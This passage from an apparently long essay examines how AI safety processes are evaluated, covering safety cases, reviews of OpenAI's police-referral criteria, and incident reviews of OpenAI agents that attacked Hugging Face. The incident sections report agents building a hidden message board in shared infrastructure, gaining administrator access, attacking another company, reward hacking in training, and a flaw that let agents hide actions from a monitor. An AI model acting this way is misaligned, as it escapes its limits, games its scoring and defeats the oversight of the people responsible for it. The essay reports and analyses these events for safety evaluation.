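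OpenAI has moved in this direction since the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs of their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Later that month, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits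 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### How a safety case can mislead

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. An agent clever enough to fool the monitor may also be clever enough to break containment. If containment failed in half of the cases that the monitor missed, sabotage would succeed once in 20,000 tasks, 50 times the rate given in the safety case. This could happen even if the separate tests of each safeguard were accurate. The Hugging Face attack began in test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and OpenAI now says that it should not rely on such isolation alone.

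Google DeepMind has published one of the most explicit safety cases for an AI model. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. The argument is roughly this:

To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and an understanding of its own situation. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so it cannot cause such harm.

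The conclusion follows from the premises, but six outside reviewers who spent about a day a week on the case for three months found the first premise poorly supported. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that this premise rests largely on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The case promised threat modelling and examples for this step, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. The case also did not define "severe harm", and another DeepMind paper describes it only as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". The reviewers therefore adopted a more precise definition, including losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.

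The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error cost Knight Capital, a trading firm, more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerns a model that intends harm. Still, the CrowdStrike example weakens the premise. If one bad update can pass ordinary checks and do that much harm, a hostile model might only need to make a change that looks like an honest mistake.

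The reviewers warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. A long document with many test results can make a conclusion seem well supported even if its most important premise has hardly any evidence. More tests of Gemini's stealth would have made the case longer without adding evidence for the premise about how much stealth a model needs. The problem is probably common. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods, and they list weaknesses such as comparisons with no stated threshold and test results with no stated quality standard.

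In some ways, DeepMind's case supports the use of safety cases. The reviewers praised its clarity, and they could challenge the first premise only because DeepMind had written it down. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide anything or meant it as research. For catastrophic risks, requiring a safety case seems better than relying on a developer's unexplained judgement, provided that outsiders can examine the case and a weak premise can delay a release.

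A safety case also assumes that its list of ways to cause harm is complete and that each premise holds in real use. Outsiders can test both assumptions by drawing up their own list before they read the developer's, and by looking for counterexamples to each premise, as DeepMind's reviewers did. They can test whether safeguards fail independently by running them together against the same staged attacks. The developer should also name in advance the observations that would invalidate the case. This matters particularly for DeepMind's case, because developers are deliberately making models better at some of the skills that DeepMind says Gemini lacks.

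Regulators could also test the reviewers by giving them a mixture of sound safety cases and cases with a deliberately planted serious flaw. In a similar test on 26 replications, ROGUE-AI's automated reviews rejected all 8 faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. If a panel of experts approved most of the flawed safety cases, its approval of a real one would be weak evidence that the case was sound.

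## Incident reviews, expert reviews and systematic reviews

"Review" can mean a team working out how an attack happened, a panel approving a safety case, or a researcher collecting every trial of a hospital procedure. After an outbreak of food poisoning, for example, investigators might trace the illness to one restaurant's undercooked chicken. A hygiene inspector might check whether the kitchen has good rules and follows them. A researcher might gather all the studies of whether hygiene inspections reduce food poisoning.

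An *incident review* reconstructs one failure. An *expert review*, or audit, examines whether a process is well designed and whether people follow it. A *systematic review* uses a stated method to find all the studies on a question and grades their reliability. A company that says "independent reviewers have looked at our safety process" could mean any of these, but only a systematic review directly addresses whether such processes reduce harm.

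### OpenAI's claim about the Tumbler Ridge account

O'Leary's February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister contains a very short incident review. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the shooter's first account to the police under its new criteria "if it were discovered today".

The claim is probably true, since the new criteria no longer require a user to mention a target, a means and a time. But many bad rules would also have caught the shooter, such as one that sent the police every account banned for violent content. Judging the new criteria requires knowing how many harmless people they refer, and the letter doesn't give that number. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more users to be wrongly flagged, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He points to automated reporting of child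 abuse images, which has flagged parents who photographed their own child in the bath.

The phrase "if it were discovered" also leaves out how the account would be discovered. Looser referral criteria make no difference to an account that no reviewer sees, such as the shooter's second one. The letter does not say what the police, who already knew the household, would have done with a referral.

How fair a test this case provides depends on when OpenAI changed the criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about the exact date. If the change came before the shooting, the test is fairer because nobody wrote the criteria with this case in mind, but the shooter may then have been using her second account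 while the new criteria were in force. If OpenAI adjusted the criteria after the shooting, we would expect them to fit the case.

### A fairer test of the referral criteria

People who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was easier to predict than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. OpenAI could avoid this by having reviewers apply the old and new criteria to past cases without knowing what happened next:

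1. **Draw a mixed sample.** It should include every flagged user who is known to have gone on to attack someone, and a random selection of the other flagged users.
2. **Hide the outcomes.** Staff remove names, dates and everything written after the original decision. They leave out the Tumbler Ridge account, which every reviewer would recognise.
3. **Separate the reviewers.** One group applies the criteria of June 2025 and another applies the present ones. Neither knows how many of the cases are dangerous.
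4. **Scale up the results.** If the sample contains one in every 100 of the other users, each of those referred stands for 100 people.

Suppose the sample has 20 users who later attacked someone and 480 drawn from the 48,000 not known to have done so. The table gives invented results for the old criteria and two possible results for the new ones.

| | Attackers referred, of 20 | Others referred, of 480 | Others referred, scaled to 48,000 |
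|---|---|---|---|
| Old criteria | 6 | 2 | 200 |
| New criteria, if precise | 14 | 4 | 400 |
| New criteria, if indiscriminate | 14 | 24 | 2,400 |

In both versions, the new criteria catch eight more attackers. For each extra attacker, they refer 25 more harmless people in the precise version and 275 more in the indiscriminate version. OpenAI's statement about the Tumbler Ridge account is compatible with either version. A real test would need a larger sample of harmless users, because two referrals out of 480 could easily represent as few as 25 people or as many as 700.

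Some outcomes would be recorded wrongly, because OpenAI will not have heard about every attack and a user whom the police stopped because of a referral will look harmless. The test would also measure only who gets referred. Finding out whether referral prevents attacks would require one of the comparisons described earlier, such as randomising borderline cases.

OpenAI may already have done part of this work. After a call with Altman in March 2026, the minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would apply its new standards to previously flagged cases and report any it had missed, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*), but by September the minister's office was saying that OpenAI had undertaken a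 review of past cases. Neither OpenAI nor the minister's office appears to have published the results. Even a count of the extra referrals would show roughly how much wider the new criteria are, though not how many of the newly referred users were dangerous. Staff who are looking for missed threats under political pressure are also likely to find more of them than reviewers who don't know the purpose of the exercise.

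### What caused the attack on Hugging Face

Two much longer incident reviews appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on how its agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

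The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all download software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory. They discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with the text in their names. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way.

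The best-supported cause is that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence because it compares tasks within the same test, with the same models and network. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board.

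OpenAI also blames training. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. Such probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The explanation is plausible, but the increase does not show which part of the training caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a better test that METR recommends: removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

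The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents had worked out how to generate valid flags within hours, but believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. The difference affects prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet would help only against agents looking for answers, not information about the scorer.

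### The warnings that came before

OpenAI's report also describes a failed escalation process. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They repaired the damage, but incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

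Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In both the June alert and the Tumbler Ridge case, software detected the problem, but a person reviewed it and decided it did not meet the threshold for escalation, so better detection alone would not have helped at that point.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for that decision. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. In June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. The new rule should work well if false alarms are rare, but if they come several times a day, staff will either keep halting legitimate research or get into the habit of declaring alerts false.

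### What the incident reviews could not say about new safeguards

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim has the same form and weaknesses as the one about the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, knowing what to look for, and the report does not give the system's false alarm rate. An alert would have prevented the breach only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert in June.

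Two of OpenAI's preliminary experiments are more informative. The first at least has a comparator, and it found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that customers' coding agents use. In the other, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each recorded run OpenAI tried. To measure false alarms too, OpenAI could run the same reviewer on several months of ordinary research and count the harmless actions it flags.

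Wijk and colleagues did not assess the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's planned remedies or how the behaviour arose in training. These topics were outside the seven questions that OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on, which included which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Their report is therefore not independent confirmation that the new safeguards work. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This is an informed opinion that nobody has tested.

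The investigation had practical limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack. This meant they could not check whether it would behave the same way under slightly different conditions. Most of the 1,300 or so transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and interpreting the agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

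An incident review cannot show how common an event is. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). California, which is suing the company, alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To learn whether the new safeguards reduce such incidents, one would need to count the incidents by a fixed definition, and the tasks that agents ran.

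### Canada's review of OpenAI's protocols

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, is conducting an expert review of how OpenAI handles dangerous users. Solomon announced in March 2026 that he would ask it to examine the company's model and advise his office. In April he said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The review was still under way in late September, and the institute appears not to have published any findings.

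OpenAI's new measures include direct contact with a police cybercrime centre and a stronger process for assessing threats. "Those actions matter, but it would be premature to say they are sufficient," the minister's office said at that point, in a statement quoted in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. This is a fair reading of the evidence. The office did not find that the measures have failed, though critics of OpenAI may be tempted to quote the statement that way.

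What the review can establish depends on what the institute has seen. Written protocols are enough to judge the design of a process, such as whether anyone is responsible for a flagged case at weekends. To judge whether staff follow the protocols, the institute would also need to see cases, but Solomon mentioned only protocols. As of February, OpenAI had not shared the Tumbler Ridge conversations with the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Solomon's office said in September that he had not known of the specific exchanges that Mother Jones reported.

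If the institute does get to see cases, it should pick them itself. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers wrongly dismiss 5% of the cases they close. A random sample of 60 closed cases would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. If OpenAI chose the 60, the sample might include none, even if its staff only meant to pick clear examples. Even if the institute found that the protocols were sensible and that staff followed them perfectly, it would not know whether they prevented any attacks. Surgical checklists were also a sensible design, but their introduction in Ontario was not associated with significant reductions in deaths or complications.

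### Independence and the choice of evidence

People usually ask who paid a reviewer, and the trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests they should. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse the data. But a reviewer who takes no money can still depend on the company for evidence, permission to publish and future invitations.

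The Hugging Face investigation shows how the selection of evidence can affect a review, and how reviewers can check that selection. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. Agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack would be under-represented in that set. After the researchers pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers then checked for themselves how complete this set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

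Control over publication has varied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the Hugging Face report, but the researchers could say whether anything important was missing, and they said nothing was missing except where the report noted it. METR and Redwood worked under stricter terms when they carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

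In that pilot, a good expert review found a specific weakness that the company's own staff had missed or left in place. However, a list of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain. The review also covered the system only as it stood by 21 July, before much of the expansion that OpenAI's claim about earlier detection relies on.

Investigators' wish for future access is harder to regulate. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with legal powers would not need to be invited back. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the discussion site LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates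 transport accidents, with a law compelling companies to cooperate after serious incidents.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The terms are nevertheless better than the pilot's, because readers will be able to tell roughly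 where information is missing.

### How a systematic review works

Expert reviewers rely on their judgement of a process, whereas systematic reviewers rely on studies of its effects. Systematic reviewers first write down the question, the kinds of study they will accept and the outcomes they care about. They then search several databases and trial registers, and usually two people independently decide which studies qualify. These steps prevent people from picking only the studies they like. Someone selling crisis messages could cite the Koko trial and leave out the less favourable Dutch one, but a systematic reviewer would have to include both.

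The reviewers next assess each study's *risk of bias*. They check, for example, whether the people assigning participants could have influenced who got the process, how many participants dropped out, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they had planned to.

*Publication bias* occurs when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. Suppose 40 companies test a process that has no effect, and chance typically moves each estimate by about 10 percentage points. Around 20 companies will see a reduction in harm, averaging 8%. If only those 20 publish, a reviewer who combines their results will find an 8% reduction, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 12%. Reviewers look for warning signs, such as small studies that report much larger effects than big ones, and search registers for trials that were started but never reported. Neither method works well for AI companies,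 which can run internal tests without registering them.

Finally, reviewers grade the whole body of evidence for each outcome. The most common system is GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies traditionally starts at low. Reviewers can lower the grade for five reasons. The table shows how each reason applies to the Koko and Dutch trials when they are used as evidence that a crisis message on a general-purpose chatbot would prevent suicide attempts.

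| Reason to lower the grade | The two trials |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Most of Koko's users did not answer the follow-up question |
| Inconsistency | Koko's users reported more contact with crisis services, but the Dutch visitors did not click more often |
| Indirectness | Neither trial tested a general-purpose chatbot or counted suicide attempts |
| Imprecision | Koko's interval ran from a 3% to a 46% increase |
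| Publication bias | Companies may have run similar tests and kept them private |

Three serious concerns would be enough to lower the evidence from high to very low. Reviewers can also raise the grade of non-randomised evidence, mainly when the effect is very large, when greater use of the process is associated with a larger effect, or when the likely biases would have hidden a benefit. The fall of over 80% in catheter infections in Michigan might qualify for a higher grade.

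### Which non-randomised studies count

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, has a group for studies of how health services are run. The Effective Practice and Organisation of Care group (EPOC) accepts some studies without random assignment, because hospitals and governments often introduce a change without a trial. It sets minimum conditions:

- A controlled before-and-after study needs at least two sites with the process and two without it, measured over the same periods.
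- An interrupted time series needs a clearly defined starting point for the process, and at least three measurements before it and three after.

Two sites are required because a single site can have a new manager or an unusual year, and the analyst cannot separate the effects of those from the effect of the process. Several of the comparisons described earlier would fail this requirement. The study of surgical checklists in eight hospitals had no comparison hospitals, and the study of Florida's red-flag law had only one state with the law. Common Sense Media's tests of teen accounts had one round before the launch, one after it and no comparison group.

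A study that meets these minimal conditions is fit for a reviewer to consider, but it may still earn a very low grade. Three monthly measurements, for instance, are usually far too few to establish a trend.

### The Cochrane review of hospital emergency teams

Jennifer McGaughey and colleagues applied these methods to hospital early-warning scores and emergency teams in a 2021 Cochrane review, *Early warning systems and rapid response systems for the prevention of patient deterioration on acute adult hospital wards*. Like the hospital trials, the review provides only indirect evidence about chatbots.

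McGaughey and colleagues found 11 eligible studies, of which seven were non-randomised and four were randomised trials with 455,226 participants in total, including the MERIT trial of Australian emergency teams. The certainty of the non-randomised evidence was so low that they based their conclusions on the trials. The trials suggested, with low certainty, that the systems may make little or no difference to deaths in hospital, unplanned intensive care admissions or length of stay. They also suggested, with moderate certainty, little or no difference in a combined measure of serious events.

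"Low certainty" means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. The review therefore does not prove that emergency teams are useless, but it also does not support the belief that they save lives, which led many hospitals to adopt them. As with CONCERN, the number of participants makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the trials randomised hospitals or wards rather than individual patients.

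The 2007 edition of the review found only two trials, with conflicting results. Fourteen years later there were more studies, but the evidence was not much more certain, partly because researchers had measured different outcomes and defined the same ones differently. McGaughey and colleagues called for an agreed set of outcomes. Their review predates the CONCERN trial, so an update might reach a more favourable conclusion about early-warning software.

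### Why a review of weak studies stays weak

Combining studies reduces the influence of chance but leaves any error they share:

> Combined estimate = true effect + average bias + chance error

Adding studies shrinks only the last term. In the earlier example, companies that average four incidents a quarter adopt a useless review process after a quarter with eight or more. Incidents at a typical company then fall from 8.7 to 4. One company's result proves little, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 86% to a rise of 50%. If a reviewer combines 20 such companies, the estimated fall is still 54%, but the interval narrows to between 40% and 65%, so the result looks conclusive even though the process did nothing.

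A careful reviewer would notice that every company had started its process after a bad quarter, and would grade the evidence as very low. She could not fix this weakness, because the companies' records don't show what would have happened without the process. A systematic review of escalation by general-purpose chatbots would have a more basic problem today, since there appear to be no published trials to include. Companies could make a future review much more useful by agreeing now on what counts as a missed threat, a false referral and a serious injury, so that their results can be combined.

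## How much evidence to require, and what to do before it exists

A systematic reviewer can simply report that nobody knows whether a process works, but a company whose users talk to its chatbot about suicide still has to decide now how the chatbot will respond. Adopting a process can be reasonable long before there is enough evidence to conclude that it reduces harm, just as it can be sensible to take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain, without believing that it will rain.

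A company should judge whether a process reduces harm only on the evidence, but the decision to adopt it also depends on what it costs, what damage it might do and how quickly the company could reverse it. A plausible argument is probably enough to justify showing a helpline number, which costs little and can be removed in an afternoon. Sending the police to a thousand homes requires much stronger evidence. It may be fine to adopt a process on thin evidence, but no one should later cite its wide adoption as proof that it works.

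### Test first, or adopt and learn

In 2007 and 2008, doctors argued about how much evidence hospitals should require before adopting safety programmes. American hospitals were adopting them quickly, and Andrew Auerbach, Seth Landefeld and Kaveh Shojania objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that evidence of results had not kept up. Auerbach wanted researchers to test each new programme as rigorously as they test medical technologies, to find out whether, how and where it worked, according to UCSF's *Evidence of results is key to improving healthcare* (2007). Davidoff (2011), in *Systems of service*, calls this the "snail" perspective and treats it as a moral stance as well as a scientific one, since people who want to serve patients well may feel obliged to know that a treatment is safe and effective before they use it.

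Donald Berwick, then president of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, took the other side in 2008. His institute had urged hospitals to adopt several such programmes, including emergency teams. AHRQ PSNet's *The science of improvement* (2015) summarises his view that randomised trials are less useful for judging these programmes because hospitals are complex and local conditions differ. One contributor to a National Academies volume went further, calling the search for "generalizable truths about what works" misplaced and preferring evaluations that inform a decision in one place.

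Berwick's point limits how far a trial's results in one hospital apply to another, but it doesn't make it easier to judge whether a programme worked where it was tried. When many things change at once, a hospital has reason to want a comparison group. Cardiac arrests also fell in the MERIT hospitals without emergency teams, so a hospital that watched only its own figures could easily have given its team too much credit.

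OpenAI's position on AI policy is close to Berwick's. Its policy blueprint of 21 October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, is mainly about cybersecurity but opens by discussing regulation in general. OpenAI wants to ensure that "perfect does not become the enemy of good", and proposes that governments establish agreed safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. Elsewhere OpenAI says time is running out to set up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

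Urgency is a good reason both to start soon and to plan the evaluation before the launch, because a company that introduces a process everywhere at once permanently loses its comparison group. OpenAI's formula includes strengthening rules but not withdrawing them. Learning from experience has to allow for finding that a safeguard doesn't help and dropping it.

### Demands for proof as a way to delay

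Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that people will use demands for evidence to stall regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They quote S. J. Green, who helped British American Tobacco play down the dangers of smoking and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

They also argue that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, in 1986. Nine successes were weak evidence, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on every flight would still survive nine in a row about 5% of the time.

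Casper and colleagues criticized a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, which held that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper's group pointed out that five of the 17 had business interests in AI that the essay did not disclose. The dispute has since narrowed. In 2025, Bommasani's group disclosed industry ties and said that governments should also make companies produce evidence, for example by monitoring harm after release. Both groups now support rules that generate information, but they still seem to differ over how much evidence should come before a rule that is costly or hard to reverse.

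Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing proof that AI is dangerous with proof that a remedy works. Casper and colleagues object to waiting for the first, and Auerbach asked for the second. A person can agree with both, because evidence that smoking kills doesn't show that a particular anti-smoking campaign saves anyone. Likewise, the killings at Tumbler Ridge are a reason to do something about dangerous users, but they don't show that referring more users to the police would prevent attacks.

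### Who should carry the burden of proof

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on certain uses is a substantive rule, while a duty to register a model or report incidents is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, which usually impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU required developers to report on the uses and effects of their models after release.

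Their argument works well for a duty to count harms but less well for a duty to report users, even though both duties govern how a company operates. Van Dort wants American lawmakers to require companies to report serious threats to a national tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. She models this on the duty to report child sexual exploitation, and thinks expert screening would help keep the police out of cases that don't need them. She concedes that it may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it isn't clear that an attack is coming.

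Her proposal may be good, but it could harm people in ways that registering a model would not. More strangers would read private conversations, more harmless people might be contacted by the police, and some users would probably stop confiding. A legislature could reasonably pass such a law without first running a trial, but it should then introduce the tipline in a few states at a time, in random order, so that researchers can measure its effects.

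A company should have stronger evidence that a safeguard works when it uses the safeguard to justify taking a risk. Suppose a company adds a monitor to coding agents that work only on copies of its customers' databases. If the monitor doesn't work, the company has wasted some money. But if the company relied on the monitor to justify giving the agents access to the live databases, customers could lose their data. The company therefore needs far better evidence about the monitor before it grants that access.

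OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, accepts a burden of this kind for the most advanced models. Developers would have to meet it at successive capability thresholds, and the first test would be whether they can still monitor what a model does. OpenAI admits that applying the standards will always involve some judgement, so it matters a great deal who applies them.

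### Which AI processes resemble parachutes

Some people think certain safeguards are too obviously useful to need a trial, and they usually compare them to parachutes. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a satirical review in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reporting that they had found no randomised trials of parachutes. They suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one.

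The joke works because nearly everyone who falls from a plane without a parachute dies, nearly everyone with one lives, the result is clear within minutes, and the parachute itself rarely hurts anyone. A safeguard with all of these features doesn't need a trial, but the combination is unusual.

In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues ran the trial and published it, also in the *BMJ*. They randomised 23 people to jump from parked aircraft, from an average height of about 60 centimetres, with either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either group was hurt. The trial showed that a study can miss a treatment's benefit if it enrols people who are in little danger. The same problem applies to escalation, because most of the people whom software flags are harmless. In the earlier invented example, reviewers referred 72 dangerous users to the police along with about 1,000 harmless ones, so even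 a perfect response could prevent attacks by only 72 of them.

A few AI safeguards come close to being parachutes:

- **Taking away an agent's permission to delete a database.** An agent that lacks the permission can't delete the database by mistake, and engineers can check this in minutes.
- **Stopping a run whose agents are attacking another company.** The attack ends if the agents have no other way to continue it.
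- **Calling an ambulance for a user who has taken an overdose and given an address.** The danger is immediate, and doctors know how to treat many overdoses.

Most of the people reached by crisis banners, parental alerts and police referrals would have been safe anyway. The benefit also depends on what several other people do next, and some of these processes can do harm. In the invented example of a chain from flag to averted attempt, displaying a crisis line number prevented one suicide attempt for every 2,200 people flagged. That benefit would be well worth having, but detecting it would require a careful comparison.

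A process may still need testing even when one of its steps, like a parachute, obviously works. Stopping the cyber tests in June 2026 would have cut off the agents' message board, but OpenAI's staff looked at the alert and let the run continue. If someone has to decide when to use such a step, and the alarm is often false, the decision needs testing even though the step doesn't. A strong feeling that something must work is a poor guide, as it was for the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

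### Adopt everywhere or test first

For a process that is not a parachute, a rough calculation can show whether to test it first. Suppose a process averts 100 harms a year if it works and causes 30 a year if it doesn't. The company thinks there is a 40% chance that it works, and expects to need it for five years. If it adopts the process everywhere and never revisits the decision, it can expect to avert:

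> 5 × (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30) = 5 × 22 = 110 net harms

Alternatively, it could introduce the process for a randomly chosen half of the population for one year, find out whether it works, and then make the right decision for the remaining four years:

> 0.5 × 22 + 4 × (0.4 × 100) = 11 + 160 = 171 net harms

Testing first averts more harm here because the company stops using the process if it turns out to do damage. If the company is instead 95% confident from the start that the process works, adopting it everywhere averts 467.5 harms and testing first averts about 427, because half the population goes a year without a process that almost certainly works. The two options avert the same amount of harm when the chance that the process works is about 73%.

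Nobody knows such a probability precisely, and people at the same company may disagree about it. When the evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the proposed action remains justified throughout the range. Here, testing first does better than both adopting everywhere and doing nothing for any probability from about 4% to 72%, so people who estimate it at 10% and at 70% should both support a trial.

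### When the trial can be wrong

The calculation so far has assumed that the trial always gives the right answer, but real trials sometimes don't, especially when the harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 harms a year would occur without the process, and a process that works prevents a tenth of them. The half of the population without the process would suffer about 500 harms during the trial, but reliably detecting a reduction of a tenth takes about 1,500. Even if the process works, this trial would therefore produce a statistically significant result only 37% of the time.

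What the company does with an uncertain result then matters more than whether it runs the trial:

| What the company does | Net harms averted in five years, at a 40% chance that the process works |
|---|---|
| Adopts everywhere and never checks | 110 |
| Tests for a year and always gets the right answer | 171 |
| Tests for a year and keeps the process only if the benefit is statistically significant | About 69 |
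| Tests for a year and keeps the process if the half that had it suffered fewer harms | About 140 |

Requiring statistical significance would be worse than not testing at all, because the company would usually discard a process that works. Significance is a standard for drawing conclusions, and a company that has to choose may do better to pick the option whose results look better, while admitting that it still doesn't know whether the process works.

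Berwick's side could fairly object that the table omits their preferred option of adopting everywhere and continuing to learn. If the company adopted the process everywhere, checked after a year and always made the right decision, it would avert 182 net harms, more than with the half rollout. The case for a comparison group therefore depends entirely on how often the company would decide wrongly without one. To match the 140 in the table, a before-and-after comparison would have to be right about 82% of the time.

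That is hard to achieve if companies adopt processes after bad periods. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, a company that started a useless process after an unusually bad quarter would see incidents fall 96% of the time. If harmful processes looked successful that often, and working ones always looked successful, adopting everywhere and checking after a year would avert about 113 net harms, almost the same as adopting everywhere without checking. With years of stable monthly data, the same approach might do very well.

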